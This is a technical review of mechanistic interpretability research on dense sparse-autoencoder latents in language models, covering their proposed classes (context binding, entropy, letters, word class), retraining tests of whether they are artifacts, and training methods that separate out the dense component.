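Some latents in the middle layers fire on long unbroken stretches of text, and position in the text does not explain this pattern. Within one text, each seems to follow a specific subject, but the subject differs from text to text. For example, latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 form an antipodal pair. In one text, 7541 fired on facts about a casino and 2009 on the search for a buyer. In another, 7541 fired on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

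Sun and colleagues gave a language model examples of text on which latent 7541 fires and had it write explanations. The explanations were often specific when all five examples came from the same text, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, but vague when they came from five different texts, such as lists of related items. One hypothesis is that the direction has no fixed meaning and works like a register, holding whichever of two current subjects is active.

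Sun and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a prompt of at least 400 tokens from the RedPajama dataset and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair had fired. They then generated one continuation without steering and one steered toward each latent. To steer, they removed the pair's directions from the activation at the last token and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier activation in that text. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview then judged each continuation as closer to one latent's phrases, closer to the other's, or unclear.

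They measure success by the share of changed judgements that moved toward the latent they steered to. If steering only scrambled the continuation, about half of the switches between the two latents would go the right way. Several pairs exceeded the 75% cutoff, including one at layer 13 (81.5%) and latents 14906 and 14599 at layer 12 (76.5%).

They then repeated the judging with phrases from other texts. The table gives the share of "unclear" judgements for the 11 highest-scoring pairs, which lie between layers 12 and 17.

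| Phrases shown to the judge | Lowest pair | Average over pairs | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same text as the prompt | 2.4% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| From other texts | 53.1% | 69% | 79.8% |

The success rates are good evidence that the model uses these directions to choose what to write about next. The rise in unclear judgements is weaker evidence for binding, because it counts against a concrete fixed meaning but does little to rule out an abstract one. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge would fire on phrases about the bridge in any text, so a judge could still match them with a continuation about the bridge. But a latent for an abstract property, such as naming a specific thing, could fire on phrases about healthcare and also produce a continuation about a casino, which would resemble those phrases very little. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily rule out a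 general property that is hard to interpret. Running the same procedure on ordinary sparse latents would show how often the judge answers "unclear" when a latent does have a fixed meaning.

### The unembedding nullspace and entropy

A transformer's unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. A singular value decomposition of $W_U$ gives perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how strongly the logits respond to each one. Some directions at the bottom of the list have almost no effect on the logits, and researchers call the subspace they span the unembedding's effective nullspace.

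In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found such a subspace in GPT-2 small. The singular values drop sharply to almost zero for the last dozen or so of the 768 directions. A few neurons in the last layer have unusually large output weights but write almost exclusively into this subspace. Training penalizes large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues inferred that these neurons must do something useful without changing the logits directly.

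The explanation lies in the normalization step just before the unembedding, which divides the activation by a measure of its size. Split the final activation $x$ into a visible part $x_v$ and a part $x_n$ in the nullspace. Leaving out details such as centering and learned scales, the logits are

$$W_U\,\frac{x_v + x_n}{\|x_v + x_n\|}\sqrt{D} \;\approx\; \frac{W_U x_v}{\sqrt{\|x_v\|^2 + \|x_n\|^2}}\sqrt{D}.$$

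The nullspace part disappears from the numerator but stays in the denominator, so increasing it lengthens $x_n$ and shrinks all the logits by the same factor. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become more even and the prediction's entropy rises. Suppose the visible part has length 100 and two competing tokens have logits 3 apart. The model gives the one with the higher logit a probability of 95%. If a component of length 75 appears in the nullspace, the total length becomes 125, the gap shrinks to 2.4, and the probability falls to 92%.

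Stolfo and colleagues tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its average, once normally and once with the normalization factor frozen at its original value. The frozen version leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The two versions changed the loss by about the same amount for 100 random neurons, but the frozen version had a much smaller effect for six entropy neurons, their name for the neurons that write into the nullspace. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. When the model detects repeated text, these neurons lower its confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it stops.

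*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) describes another use of the same region in the LLaMa2 models. It defines the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values as "dark", a much larger set than the dozen directions in GPT-2 small. In the 13B model, the feed-forward block of layer 3 writes a very long, almost entirely dark vector at the start token. Attention heads in later layers attend to this token, which researchers call an attention sink, when there is nothing useful to gather. Removing the dark part from the start token alone clearly damaged the model's predictions, while swapping the dark parts of all other tokens between texts did no special damage.

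Sun and colleagues looked for SAE latents that represent the nullspace of Gemma 2 2B at layer 25, the last one. They counted a latent as nullspace-aligned if more than 20% of its encoder direction's length lay in the ten directions with the smallest singular values. Only 0.4% of latents, or about 65, met this threshold. Three quarters of these were dense, making up 40% of all dense latents at that layer.

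A random direction in the model's 2,304 dimensions would have about 0.07 of its length in the nullspace, so the 0.2 cutoff is well above chance. But squared lengths add up across perpendicular directions, and 0.2 of the length is only 4% of the squared length, so a latent near the cutoff lies mostly outside the nullspace. These latents also have token patterns that are hard to interpret, and they mostly promote rare tokens that the model saw too few times in training to learn well.

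Sun and colleagues intervened on the latents with a fraction above 0.3, using one from each antipodal pair. They removed the information along each latent's decoder direction by fixing the activation's coefficient there at its value in the SAE's decoder bias. They measured how much this changed the entropy of the next-token prediction on 10,000 tokens of web text, and compared the results with those for 50 random latents. Some of the nullspace latents changed the entropy far more than the random ones did, and latent 14325 had the largest effect.

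Removing the line that latent 14325 shares with its partner, 13748, lowered the entropy of the model's output. This fits the mechanism, since a shorter activation leads to larger logits and a more confident prediction. When Sun and colleagues froze the normalization factor and repeated the ablation, the change in entropy was much smaller. The pair's combined activation also correlated strongly with the entropy.

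The frozen test is unusually clear because it was run at the last layer, where only the normalization and the unembedding remain. Any effect lost by freezing the factor must therefore have come through normalization. The comparison with random latents is less informative because nearly all latents in the SAE are sparse, so removing a random one's direction usually removes little from the activation. Dense latents outside the nullspace, or directions with the same variance, would make a stricter comparison.

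Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of these carry the attention-sink signal instead. That is unlikely at layer 25, the last layer, because no attention follows it. Cancedda also found that the final layers of LLaMa2 13B erase the sink vector at the start token, and Gemma Scope leaves start tokens out of its training data. Cancedda identified other tokens that draw steady attention from many later ones and have an unusually large dark part from about layer 13. These made up only 3% of the cases examined, so a latent that followed them would not be dense.

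### Letters and word classes

Alphabet latents promote or suppress many next tokens that start with the same letter. Sun and colleagues found them by multiplying each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which gives the latent's direct contribution to every logit. They found 114 alphabet latents at layer 25, the final layer. Of these, 21 were dense, making up 20% of the layer's dense latents. No other layer had dense alphabet latents. Some letters have several latents of different breadth. One latent for tokens starting with B, mostly with "br", fires on 0.6% of tokens, while a latent for R fires on 16%.

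The test uses only weights, so it shows how a latent would shift the output when it fires, but not when or why it fires. Judging by their densities, these latents seem to track something more graded than a prediction of the next letter. The latent for U fires on 11% of tokens, but far fewer English words start with U, so it must fire mostly where the next token starts with something else. It may code how plausible a U-word would be, or which of many possible words are still likely. Ablating the latent and measuring the change in the probability of U-words would help check this, but Sun and colleagues did not report such an ablation for this class.

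Meaningful-word latents track the current token's part of speech. Sun and colleagues ran the model on 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English text with a part-of-speech label on every word. They tested how well each label predicts whether a latent fires. Single categories such as "verb" were poor predictors, so they grouped nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as "meaningful words".

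The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), for which 0.5 is chance. When the predictor and the outcome are both yes-or-no, as here, it simplifies to

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12\big[P(\text{meaningful} \mid \text{fires}) + P(\text{not meaningful} \mid \text{silent})\big].$$

Many dense latents in the early layers scored about 0.8, meaning that a word's class matches whether the latent fires about 80% of the time, averaged over firing and silent tokens. There are still many exceptions. In a pair at layer 2, one latent fires on meaning-heavy words, and the other fires on function words such as "the" and "in" but also on proper nouns, which belong to the meaning-heavy group. Trying several groupings and keeping the best also makes a high score easier to reach, although the chosen grouping is close to the standard linguistic notion of a content word.

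### Principal components

*Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a workshop paper, reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. The later, fuller study by Sun and colleagues found that only one antipodal pair consistently had a cosine above 0.75 with the first principal component (PC1). The other dense latents had only a small part of their length in PC1, or even in the top five components together, although the top components hold much of the variance. At layer 12, changing the SAE's L0 or dictionary size neither removed the PC1 latents nor added many more.

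These latents usually have no obvious interpretation and pass none of the other tests. A cosine of 0.75 is also a loose match, since it leaves 44% of the latent's squared length in other directions.

Delisle and Tan report much less orderly results for models with massive activations. When they trained the same SAE twice, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in the other, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. They attribute this to PC1, which SAEs can rebuild from many different combinations of latents.

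The difference may come from the training data. In Gemma 2 2B's middle layer, PC1's large share of the variance came mostly from special tokens. Gemma Scope excludes these tokens when training its SAEs, so the training activations probably have a moderate dense signal along PC1 that one pair of latents can represent, rather than a few enormous outliers.

### Changes from layer to layer

The classes appear in a rough order by layer. Latents in the early layers mostly respond to the current token and its position in the sentence or paragraph. The context-binding latents appear in the middle layers, and the latents that act on the output, through letters or entropy, are concentrated in the last layers.

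Across layers, the number of dense latents changes less than their meaning. Sun and colleagues counted the latents with densities above 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% at every layer. The fraction above each threshold was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. Layers 0 to 4 had spikes at the 5% and 10% thresholds but not at the higher ones. The extra latents in these spikes mostly track parts of speech, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the spikes come from variation in SAE training rather than a real change in what the model represents.

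To see whether the same directions stay dense across layers, they took the subspace spanned by the latents with density above 20% at each layer and measured the principal angles between the subspaces for every pair of layers. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen. A median angle near 0° means the subspaces largely coincide, and one near 90° means they overlap little.

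Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another. The dense subspaces of the last few layers differ strongly from both. With the 10% threshold, the same groups appear but overlap less. The subspaces spanned by 100 random non-dense latents from each layer are almost perpendicular for every pair of layers.

The stability of the subspace is partly expected, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer changes it. This alone doesn't produce overlap, since sparse latents chosen separately at each layer span subspaces that barely overlap. But two random samples of 100 latents from 16,000 are unlikely to contain the same feature, whereas the dense set includes every frequently active latent. A closer control would match each sparse latent with its nearest counterpart in the other layer. The angles also compare only directions, so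 a direction that stays dense from layer 10 to layer 22 could still carry different information at each.

### How much the classes explain

Sun and colleagues say they have explained fewer than half of the dense latents, though the share varies by layer. At layer 25, the nullspace and alphabet classes alone make up 60% of the dense latents if they don't overlap, so coverage must be lower at most other layers.

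Some of the remaining latents have known properties but no class. A group of dense latents aligns closely with the SAE's decoder bias. Perhaps the mean offset varies in strength from token to token, and the SAE uses these latents to correct for it. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, another earlier workshop paper, mentions latents that fire on numeric data. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that push predictions toward or away from each token's overall frequency. Token frequency is relevant to every prediction and could also produce dense latents, but none of the six tests checks for it.

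The interpretive work covers essentially one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity setting per layer. A limited search found no 2026 study that repeats the six tests on another model. The closest independent evidence is in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), where Brian Chen and Josh Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, trained on Haiku. A transcoder has a sparse hidden layer like an SAE's, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the language model's feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing its own input.

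Chen and Batson could plausibly interpret six of the ten features, and many of the dense features concern tokenization or grammar. These include features for content words, newlines and commas, and one for places where a sentence or clause could end. The content-word feature closely resembles the meaningful-word class in Gemma 2 2B. Chen and Batson were surprised to find such features in so large a dictionary, because larger dictionaries tend to split broad features into narrower ones. They present these findings as preliminary, since they read examples but ran no interventions.

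The transcoder features did not form antipodal pairs. Even the two closest to opposite in meaning, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it could, had a cosine of only −0.14. Chen and Batson argue that this is not a contradiction, because a transcoder feature describes a transformation the model performs, and two transformations with opposite triggers need not have opposite effects. Antipodal pairs may therefore reflect how an SAE codes a signed coordinate more than how a language model computes with it.

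Sun and colleagues also warn that dense latents may mix several of the model's own dense signals, as the theory suggests when those signals share a subspace. A latent that correlates with both sentence and paragraph position might be such a mixture, and then neither label would be quite right.

Their most serious reservation is that some dense latents may be noisy sums of many sparse features, with no dense signal behind them. The tests for the six classes differ in how well they rule this out. If a model has thousands of sparse features for particular nouns and verbs, and their directions share a small common component, a latent along that component would fire on most content words and pass the part-of-speech test, even if the model did not use the component for anything. A first test would be to ablate the component and check whether predictions that depend on word class get worse. The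 evidence is stronger for the context-binding pairs and the main entropy pair, because editing their directions changed the model's output in the way their proposed function predicts.

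## Retraining tests of whether dense latents are artifacts

A dense latent can correlate with word class and still exist mainly because of how researchers trained the SAE. Changing the training and checking whether dense latents still appear is a more direct test of whether they are artifacts than finding what they correlate with.

### Why dense latents looked like artifacts

The suspicion that dense latents are artifacts goes back to a 2024 comparison by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in which TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more of these hard-to-interpret latents than Gated SAEs on the same activations. The number of dense latents therefore depends at least partly on the SAE's design.

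A 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traces dense latents to the sparsity penalty, which doesn't limit how often any one latent fires. Averaged over tokens, the penalty of a JumpReLU SAE is

$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \lambda M \bar{p},$$

where $\lambda$ is the fixed price of an active latent, $M$ is the number of latents, $p_i$ is the density of latent $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average density. Only the average matters.

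The penalty doesn't reward dense latents, though, so they must reduce the reconstruction error somehow. If they are artifacts, this could happen in two ways. Training might produce a certain number of frequently active latents from almost any data, much as the TopK SAEs of Gao and colleagues did when $k$ became very large. Or a dense latent might be an aggregate that codes a direction many sparse features share, so the SAE doesn't have to code each feature fully. The retraining tests are strong evidence against the first explanation but have little bearing on the second.

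### Removing the subspace and retraining

Sun and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text, using activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They took the subspace spanned by the decoder directions of the dense latents, set the activations' component in that subspace to zero, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the comparison at two SAE sizes, 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

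SAEs of both sizes learned almost no dense latents when trained on activations with the dense subspace removed, while the control SAEs still had many. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports the same outcome. If training produced dense latents from any data, the new SAEs should have learned some along other directions. A TopK SAE must activate $k$ latents on every token even without the dense signals, and the new SAEs used latents that fire rarely.

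Sun and colleagues' control matched the number of latents, but they report no matching for variance. Matching variance exactly would be hard with ordinary sparse latents. An antipodal pair of dense latents accounts for about 100 times as much variance as a sparse latent that fires on 1% of tokens, if their signals are equally strong. Sun and colleagues' counts for the Gemma Scope SAE at layer 25 imply roughly 100 dense latents, or about 50 pairs. Matching these would take around 5,000 sparse latents, and the activations have only 2,304 dimensions, so the control would delete everything.

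The control's result was almost guaranteed, which is probably a larger weakness than the mismatch in variance. A subspace of 100 dimensions contains only about 4% of the squared length of an unrelated direction, so the dense signals were almost intact in the control activations. The control shows that deleting some directions and retraining doesn't suppress dense latents, but it doesn't test where the dense variation comes from. The mismatch probably matters less because removing variance doesn't by itself discourage dense latents. It frees slots, which makes it easier for the SAE to code any weaker dense signals that remain.

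### What an aggregate would look like

Suppose a language model has 2,000 sparse features of equal strength $a$, and each fires independently on 0.5% of tokens, so ten are active per token on average. Suppose each feature also has a cosine of 0.5 with a common direction $u$. The coefficient along $u$ is then $0.5a$ times the number of active features, so it averages $5a$ with a standard deviation of about $1.6a$.

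In SAE training, this behaves like a signed signal that is always on. The bias can absorb its average, and an antipodal pair of latents can code the variation, with at most one of the two active on any token. The pair removes up to $2.5a^2$ of squared error for that slot, while coding one sparse feature removes $a^2$. An SAE with a tight sparsity limit would therefore learn the pair, even though the language model has no dense variable here.

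If we delete $u$ from the activations and retrain, every sparse feature keeps 87% of its length, the new SAE can still learn all 2,000, and no dense latent comes back. Sun and colleagues found the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish a dense variable from an aggregate. They describe distinguishing the two as an open challenge.

Layer 25 may be an especially bad place to look for the difference, because about a fifth of the dense latents there are alphabet latents, which could come from a component shared by many sparse features for individual next tokens. According to a third-party summary of their paper, Sun and colleagues also repeated the removal test in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2.

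Dense latents persist in wide dictionaries, which is some evidence against the view that they are aggregates. If they stood in only for features without latents of their own, they would be unnecessary in a wide enough dictionary. Yet they appeared at both sizes Sun and colleagues trained, in the DeepMind team's 131,000-latent SAEs, and in Chen and Batson's transcoder with 30 million features. But a wide SAE can still have too few active latents per token, in which case the pair along $u$ remains useful even if all 2,000 features have their own latents. Raising $k$ removes this reason for dense latents, but a large enough $k$ produces them by itself.

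A regression would test the aggregate explanation more directly. After deleting the dense subspace and retraining, an experimenter could try to predict the deleted coefficients from the new SAE's latents. In the example, the coefficient along $u$ is a weighted count of active features, so a linear regression would recover it almost perfectly. A dense variable independent of the sparse features would be unpredictable. Position would probably be partly predictable, since some features fire more often early in a text, so the test is most informative when the prediction fails.

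### New seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same data can differ because they start from different random weights. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* compared SAEs trained from different seeds and found that their dense latents spanned much the same subspace, though the individual latents differed.

The theory predicts this for dense signals of similar variance. Individual latents can differ greatly between runs even when the subspaces agree perfectly. If 50 antipodal pairs cover the same 50 dimensions in both runs, and each run picks its axes at random, a latent from one run has a cosine of only about 0.35 with its closest counterpart in the other. A researcher who compared the SAEs latent by latent would conclude that they had learned different things.

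Latents that are not dense can also be unstable in this way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compared SAEs across seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes, and found many latents that did not recur individually but were concentrated in low-rank subspaces that did recur. In synthetic data with planted low-rank features, the SAEs also recovered the subspace but not the individual features. However, most of the unstable latents in real models fired rarely, and removing them had little effect on reconstruction. Dense latents carry a lot of variance, so if they are also unstable, they are an exception to that pattern.

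The seed comparison is further evidence that dense latents depend on the data. It can't rule out that they are aggregates of many features, because a direction shared by 2,000 features is the same in every run. It also makes the labels from the previous section less certain, because Sun and colleagues interpreted only one Gemma Scope SAE per layer. Another seed might have split the same subspace into latents that track different mixtures of position, topic and word class.

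Some axes, such as PC1, are probably more stable than others, since the PC1 latents persisted when L0 and dictionary size changed. Repeating the six tests on SAEs trained with several seeds would show which of the other classes persist.

### Longer training

Sun and colleagues also counted dense latents throughout training for each SAE in the removal experiment. They found that the counts stayed flat after roughly the first 100,000 steps, and concluded that dense latents are not optimization noise from late in training.

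That conclusion is fair but narrow. If dense latents were left over from an early phase in which the SAE had not yet become sparse, the number of them should have fallen during training. But it should stay flat if they lower the loss under the chosen penalty, whatever they represent. Their early appearance is also unsurprising, because gradient descent tends to fit high-variance directions first, and the direction $u$ in the example would have a quarter of all the variance.

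### Signed latents

The antipodal pairs among the dense latents fit the theory that such pairs arise because latents cannot take negative values. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the two members of a pair never fire on the same token.

If that explanation is right, lifting the ban should make the pairs disappear. According to the same third-party summary, Sun and colleagues confirmed this with an absolute-value rule like that of Zhu and colleagues. This would mean that the line shared by the two latents is not an artifact, but its split into two latents is an artifact of the SAE's design.

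It would also mean that the number of dense latents depends on the activation rule, even when the activations and the threshold stay the same. Two latents that each fire on 30% of tokens become one signed latent that fires on 60%, which halves the count. Two latents that each fire on 6% aren't dense, but the signed latent that replaces them fires on 12% and counts as dense.

Like the other tests, this one does not rule out aggregates. Antipodality shows that the SAE is coding a signed quantity on one line, but that quantity can be a sum. The number of active features on a token is sometimes above its average and sometimes below, so the coefficient along $u$ also produces an antipodal pair.

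### Penalizing frequency

Instead of deleting dense signals from the activations, Smith and colleagues changed the SAE's loss so that dense latents would be expensive. They describe the work in a part of the 2025 post titled *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*. They kept the ordinary penalty and added a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. Written out, the penalty has the form

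$$\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right),$$

where the constant $p_0$ sets the density at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. For a latent far below $p_0$, almost nothing changes. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent on 1% of tokens costs 10% more than before, while one on 40% of tokens costs five times as much.

They also considered penalizing only the squared densities, but this penalizes rare latents too little. With the average density fixed, it is equivalent to minimizing the variance of the densities, so it would reduce the number of both very rare and very frequent latents. The combined penalty leaves the lower part of the distribution alone.

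They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and compared the new penalty with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs. They chose $p_0$ to discourage latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. The penalty largely eliminated these latents and did not noticeably change the rest of the density distribution. Reconstruction was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU SAEs with the same L0, but still compared well with the Gated and TopK SAEs.

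To measure interpretability, they had a language model write an explanation of each latent from examples of text on which it fires. The model then estimated how strongly the latent would fire on new text, and the score was the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. A plain average over latents showed no clear pattern. They prefer an average weighted by density, because a few dense latents can make up a large share of the latents active on a token but barely affect a plain average. For instance, if 80 latents out of 131,000 each fire on 30% of tokens and the L0 is 100, they are 0.06% of the latents but 24% of those active on a typical token.

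On the weighted average, the new penalty tended to beat the standard one, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as L0 increased, but beyond a certain point those with the new penalty became more interpretable. Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

### Did the dense signals go away?

Removing dense latents does not necessarily remove dense signals. Smith and colleagues themselves note that the penalty may only split each dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret. They suggest the same could be happening in Gated SAEs, which would weaken the 2024 comparison that started the dispute.

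Such splitting directly lowers the penalty in the formula. With $p_0 = 0.1$, one latent active on 40% of tokens adds $2.0\lambda$ to the loss. Eight latents that divide the same tokens evenly add $0.6\lambda$ in total, whether or not the division corresponds to anything in the language model.

We can also calculate what happens if the SAE doesn't split. Suppose one antipodal pair codes a Gaussian signal with standard deviation $s$, and let $t = \sqrt{\lambda}$ be the ordinary coding threshold. The extra term raises the penalty for each additional firing, so the pair leaves more small values uncoded.

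| Signal strength | Density of each latent, ordinary penalty | Variance left | Density of each latent, new penalty with $p_0 = 0.1$ | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = t$ | 16% | 20% | 6% | 49% |
| $s = 2t$ | 31% | 3% | 16% | 21% |
| $s = 5t$ | 42% | 0.2% | 30% | 4% |

Strong signals should therefore keep their dense latents. Even with $p_0 = 0.01$, each latent for a signal of strength $5t$ would fire on about 14% of tokens. Yet the penalty removed most dense latents with little loss in reconstruction. Either the signals at layer 20 were weak or the SAE split the strong ones among sparser latents. The stable density distribution is consistent with splitting, because if about 80 dense latents each became ten sparser ones, the resulting 800 or so would be too few among 131,000 to change the distribution's shape.

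An SAE could split a two-dimensional signal more easily than a one-dimensional one. In the theory section's example, twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart split a two-dimensional signal so that each fires on only about 8% of tokens. Latents that read only a one-dimensional signal would all fire together at its extreme values, because a latent fires whenever its input exceeds a threshold. To split such a signal, the SAE would have to combine it with something else, for example by using one latent for late positions in legal text and another for late positions in computer code.

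### The dispute over the penalty

A commenter on the post objected that the dense latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace, or for a common feature with several dimensions. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable, and splitting them could improve interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features. The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc and asked why the spread of densities should matter, whereas the ordinary sparsity loss at least relates to minimizing the activations' description length, the number of bits needed to record them.

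Recording whether a latent is on takes about 0.08 bits per token if it fires on 1% of tokens and 0.88 bits if it fires on 30%, or about 8 bits per firing for the rare latent and 3 bits for the frequent one. Description length per firing is therefore lower for a dense latent than for a sparse one, but the new penalty weights the dense latent's firings more heavily.

Two members of the team replied. One thought it quite plausible that something pathological was happening, and said they had released the idea because others might find it useful, not because they were confident it was better. This member added that they would probably have checked the method more carefully if the team had continued its fundamental SAE research, which the post announced was becoming a lower priority. The other agreed that the penalty might be aimed at the wrong thing but defended ad hoc training methods, which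 have often worked well in machine learning when the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The commenter accepted this in general but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure what researchers care about.

The doubt seems justified, although the improvement in the weighted average suggests that the new latents really are easier to describe. If the SAE had merely split dense latents into equally uninterpretable parts, the average would not have changed, because the parts would have the same total density as the originals. But a latent for "late positions in legal text" is easier to describe than one for "late positions", even if the language model has one position signal and uses it the same way in all texts. Smith and colleagues did not evaluate the SAEs extensively on steering or probing, which would have been closer to a test of what the model uses.

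Sun and colleagues later argued that their results challenge efforts to remove dense latents by changing the loss, citing the DeepMind work, which shares an author, Rajamanoharan, with theirs. Whether such a penalty does harm depends on whether a dense latent represents a true dense variable or an aggregate of sparse features, which the removal experiment doesn't settle. Splitting a true dense variable makes the SAE learn latents for combinations that the model doesn't represent separately, but splitting an aggregate could bring the SAE closer to the underlying sparse features.

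### The subspace, the latents and their use

The best-supported claim in the argument over artifacts is that the dense subspace belongs to the activations and not to one training run. Deleting the subspace before retraining stopped new dense latents from forming, and SAEs trained with different seeds agreed on it. Neither would have happened if the subspace were a by-product of training. However, the direct evidence from deletion comes mostly from the last layer of one small model, and the context-binding latents, among the most interesting in the taxonomy, are in the middle layers.

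The claim that individual dense latents are real has much weaker support, and the seed comparison counts against it. A name such as "latent 7541 at layer 12" refers to a latent in one particular SAE, and retraining that SAE may not produce the same latent.

Retraining can't show whether the language model uses the dense signals. Training an SAE requires only stored activations, so the result would be the same if no later layer used the dense subspace. The evidence on this question comes from Sun and colleagues' steering and ablation experiments, which edit directions in activation space. The effects of these edits on entropy and topic don't depend on whether another seed would have placed a latent on the same line, or on whether the dense signal is a sum of many sparse features. A large component can change the model's confidence through the final normalization step even if it is such a sum.

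## Training with the dense component separated out

Deleting the dense subspace before training gives an SAE with almost no dense latents, but the SAE then cannot reconstruct a part of the activation that the language model uses. Several groups have tried to keep the dense part in the reconstruction without forcing it through a sparse code. Most of their methods give some of the activation a separate path, whereas with the frequency penalty of Smith and colleagues, the SAE still has to code dense signals in some other way.

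### A linear bottleneck beside the SAE

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, hypothesize that activations contain a low-rank dense component that matters to the model but does not suit a sparse code, and that it is a major source of dense latents. They add a small linear bottleneck in parallel with the SAE. It reads $r$ numbers from the activation and writes them back along $r$ directions, with no threshold and no limit on sign. Leaving out the auxiliary terms that SAE training often includes, a model of this kind and its loss are

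$$\hat{x} = b + AB^\top(x-b) + W_{\text{dec}}f(x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ each have $D$ rows and $r$ columns, and the sparsity rule applies only to the latents $f$. Deng and colleagues tried the bottleneck with both BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

The SAE's encoder can take as input either the whole activation or what remains after subtracting the bottleneck's output. Subtracting first doesn't let the model compute anything more, because the remainder is a linear function of the activation and the encoder's weights can do the same subtraction. The bottleneck's rank matters much more, because with $r = D$ it could copy the activation and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct. A transcoder has no such trivial solution, since its output differs from its input, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* calls linear skip connections around the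 sparse layer "strictly beneficial" for transcoders.

For a fixed SAE, the best bottleneck is the rank-$r$ linear regression of the SAE's error on the activation. Training therefore pushes the bottleneck toward whatever the latents reconstruct badly and a linear map can predict from the activation. Delisle and Tan cite Engels, Smith and Tegmark's finding that much of an SAE's error is linearly predictable from its input.

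Deng and colleagues' main results are for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where Sun and colleagues found some of the context-binding pairs. A bottleneck of rank 24, about 1% of the model's 2,304 dimensions, reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. It also improved scores on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation for both SAE designs at matched sparsity.

The probing result is stronger evidence than the perturbation result, because Chanin found that targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting did not correlate with the recovery of planted features. If matched sparsity counts only the latents, the bottleneck also gives the model 24 extra coefficients on every token, which may explain some of the gain. Delisle and Tan made a similar comparison with one extra coefficient. When the total number of coefficients was equal, 68% to 80% of the improvement in reconstruction remained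 in three models, including Gemma 2 2B.

### Removing the absorbed part

Deng and colleagues call the absorbed component a computational scaffold and identify it with the top principal components and the outlier dimensions. They removed it from the activations and compared the damage with that from other removals. Topic classification here means identifying the subject of a question from MMLU, a set of exam questions.

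| Removed | Factor by which next-token loss rose | Topic classification |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold (24 dimensions) | 7.5 | From 98.7% to chance |
| Top 24 principal components | 2.8 | |
| 787 sparse latents most aligned with the scaffold | 2.9 | |
| 2,048 sparse latents aligned with topics | | Virtually unchanged |

Missing information alone can't explain a 7.5-fold increase in loss. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so uniform guessing gives a loss of about 12.5 nats. The damaged model did worse than that unless its normal loss was below 1.7 nats, which is unlikely for ordinary text. A model that had only lost information could still predict from token frequencies and beat uniform guessing. The removal probably put the later layers into a state that doesn't occur in normal use, where they made confident, wrong predictions.

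This also suggests why two nearly identical subspaces can differ so much in effect. In the made-up example from the section on direct measurements, the first token's activation has a length of 3,000, while ordinary activations have a length of about 100. Removing its exact direction removes it completely. Removing a direction 2 degrees away leaves a vector of length $3{,}000 \times \sin 2° \approx 105$, as long as an entire ordinary activation and nearly perpendicular to the original one. The two directions have a cosine of 0.9994, so an overlap score would barely distinguish them.

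Delisle and Tan found a related effect in SAE latents. Two latents tilted by the same angle $\alpha$ to opposite sides of PC1 can rebuild a PC1 value of $c$ exactly if each has activation $c/(2\cos\alpha)$, because their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel. Deleting one latent leaves the other's perpendicular component uncancelled. For the 50 most important latents in four models, they removed only the perpendicular component of each latent's contribution, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This caused 88% to 100% of the loss increase from removing the whole latent.

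The bottleneck could produce the same problem. Its reading directions $B$ need not match its writing directions $A$, and the latents can learn during training to cancel part of its output. Subtracting that output from the activation may then add a signal as well as remove one. The bottleneck may also carry some of the mean, whereas principal components describe only variation around it.

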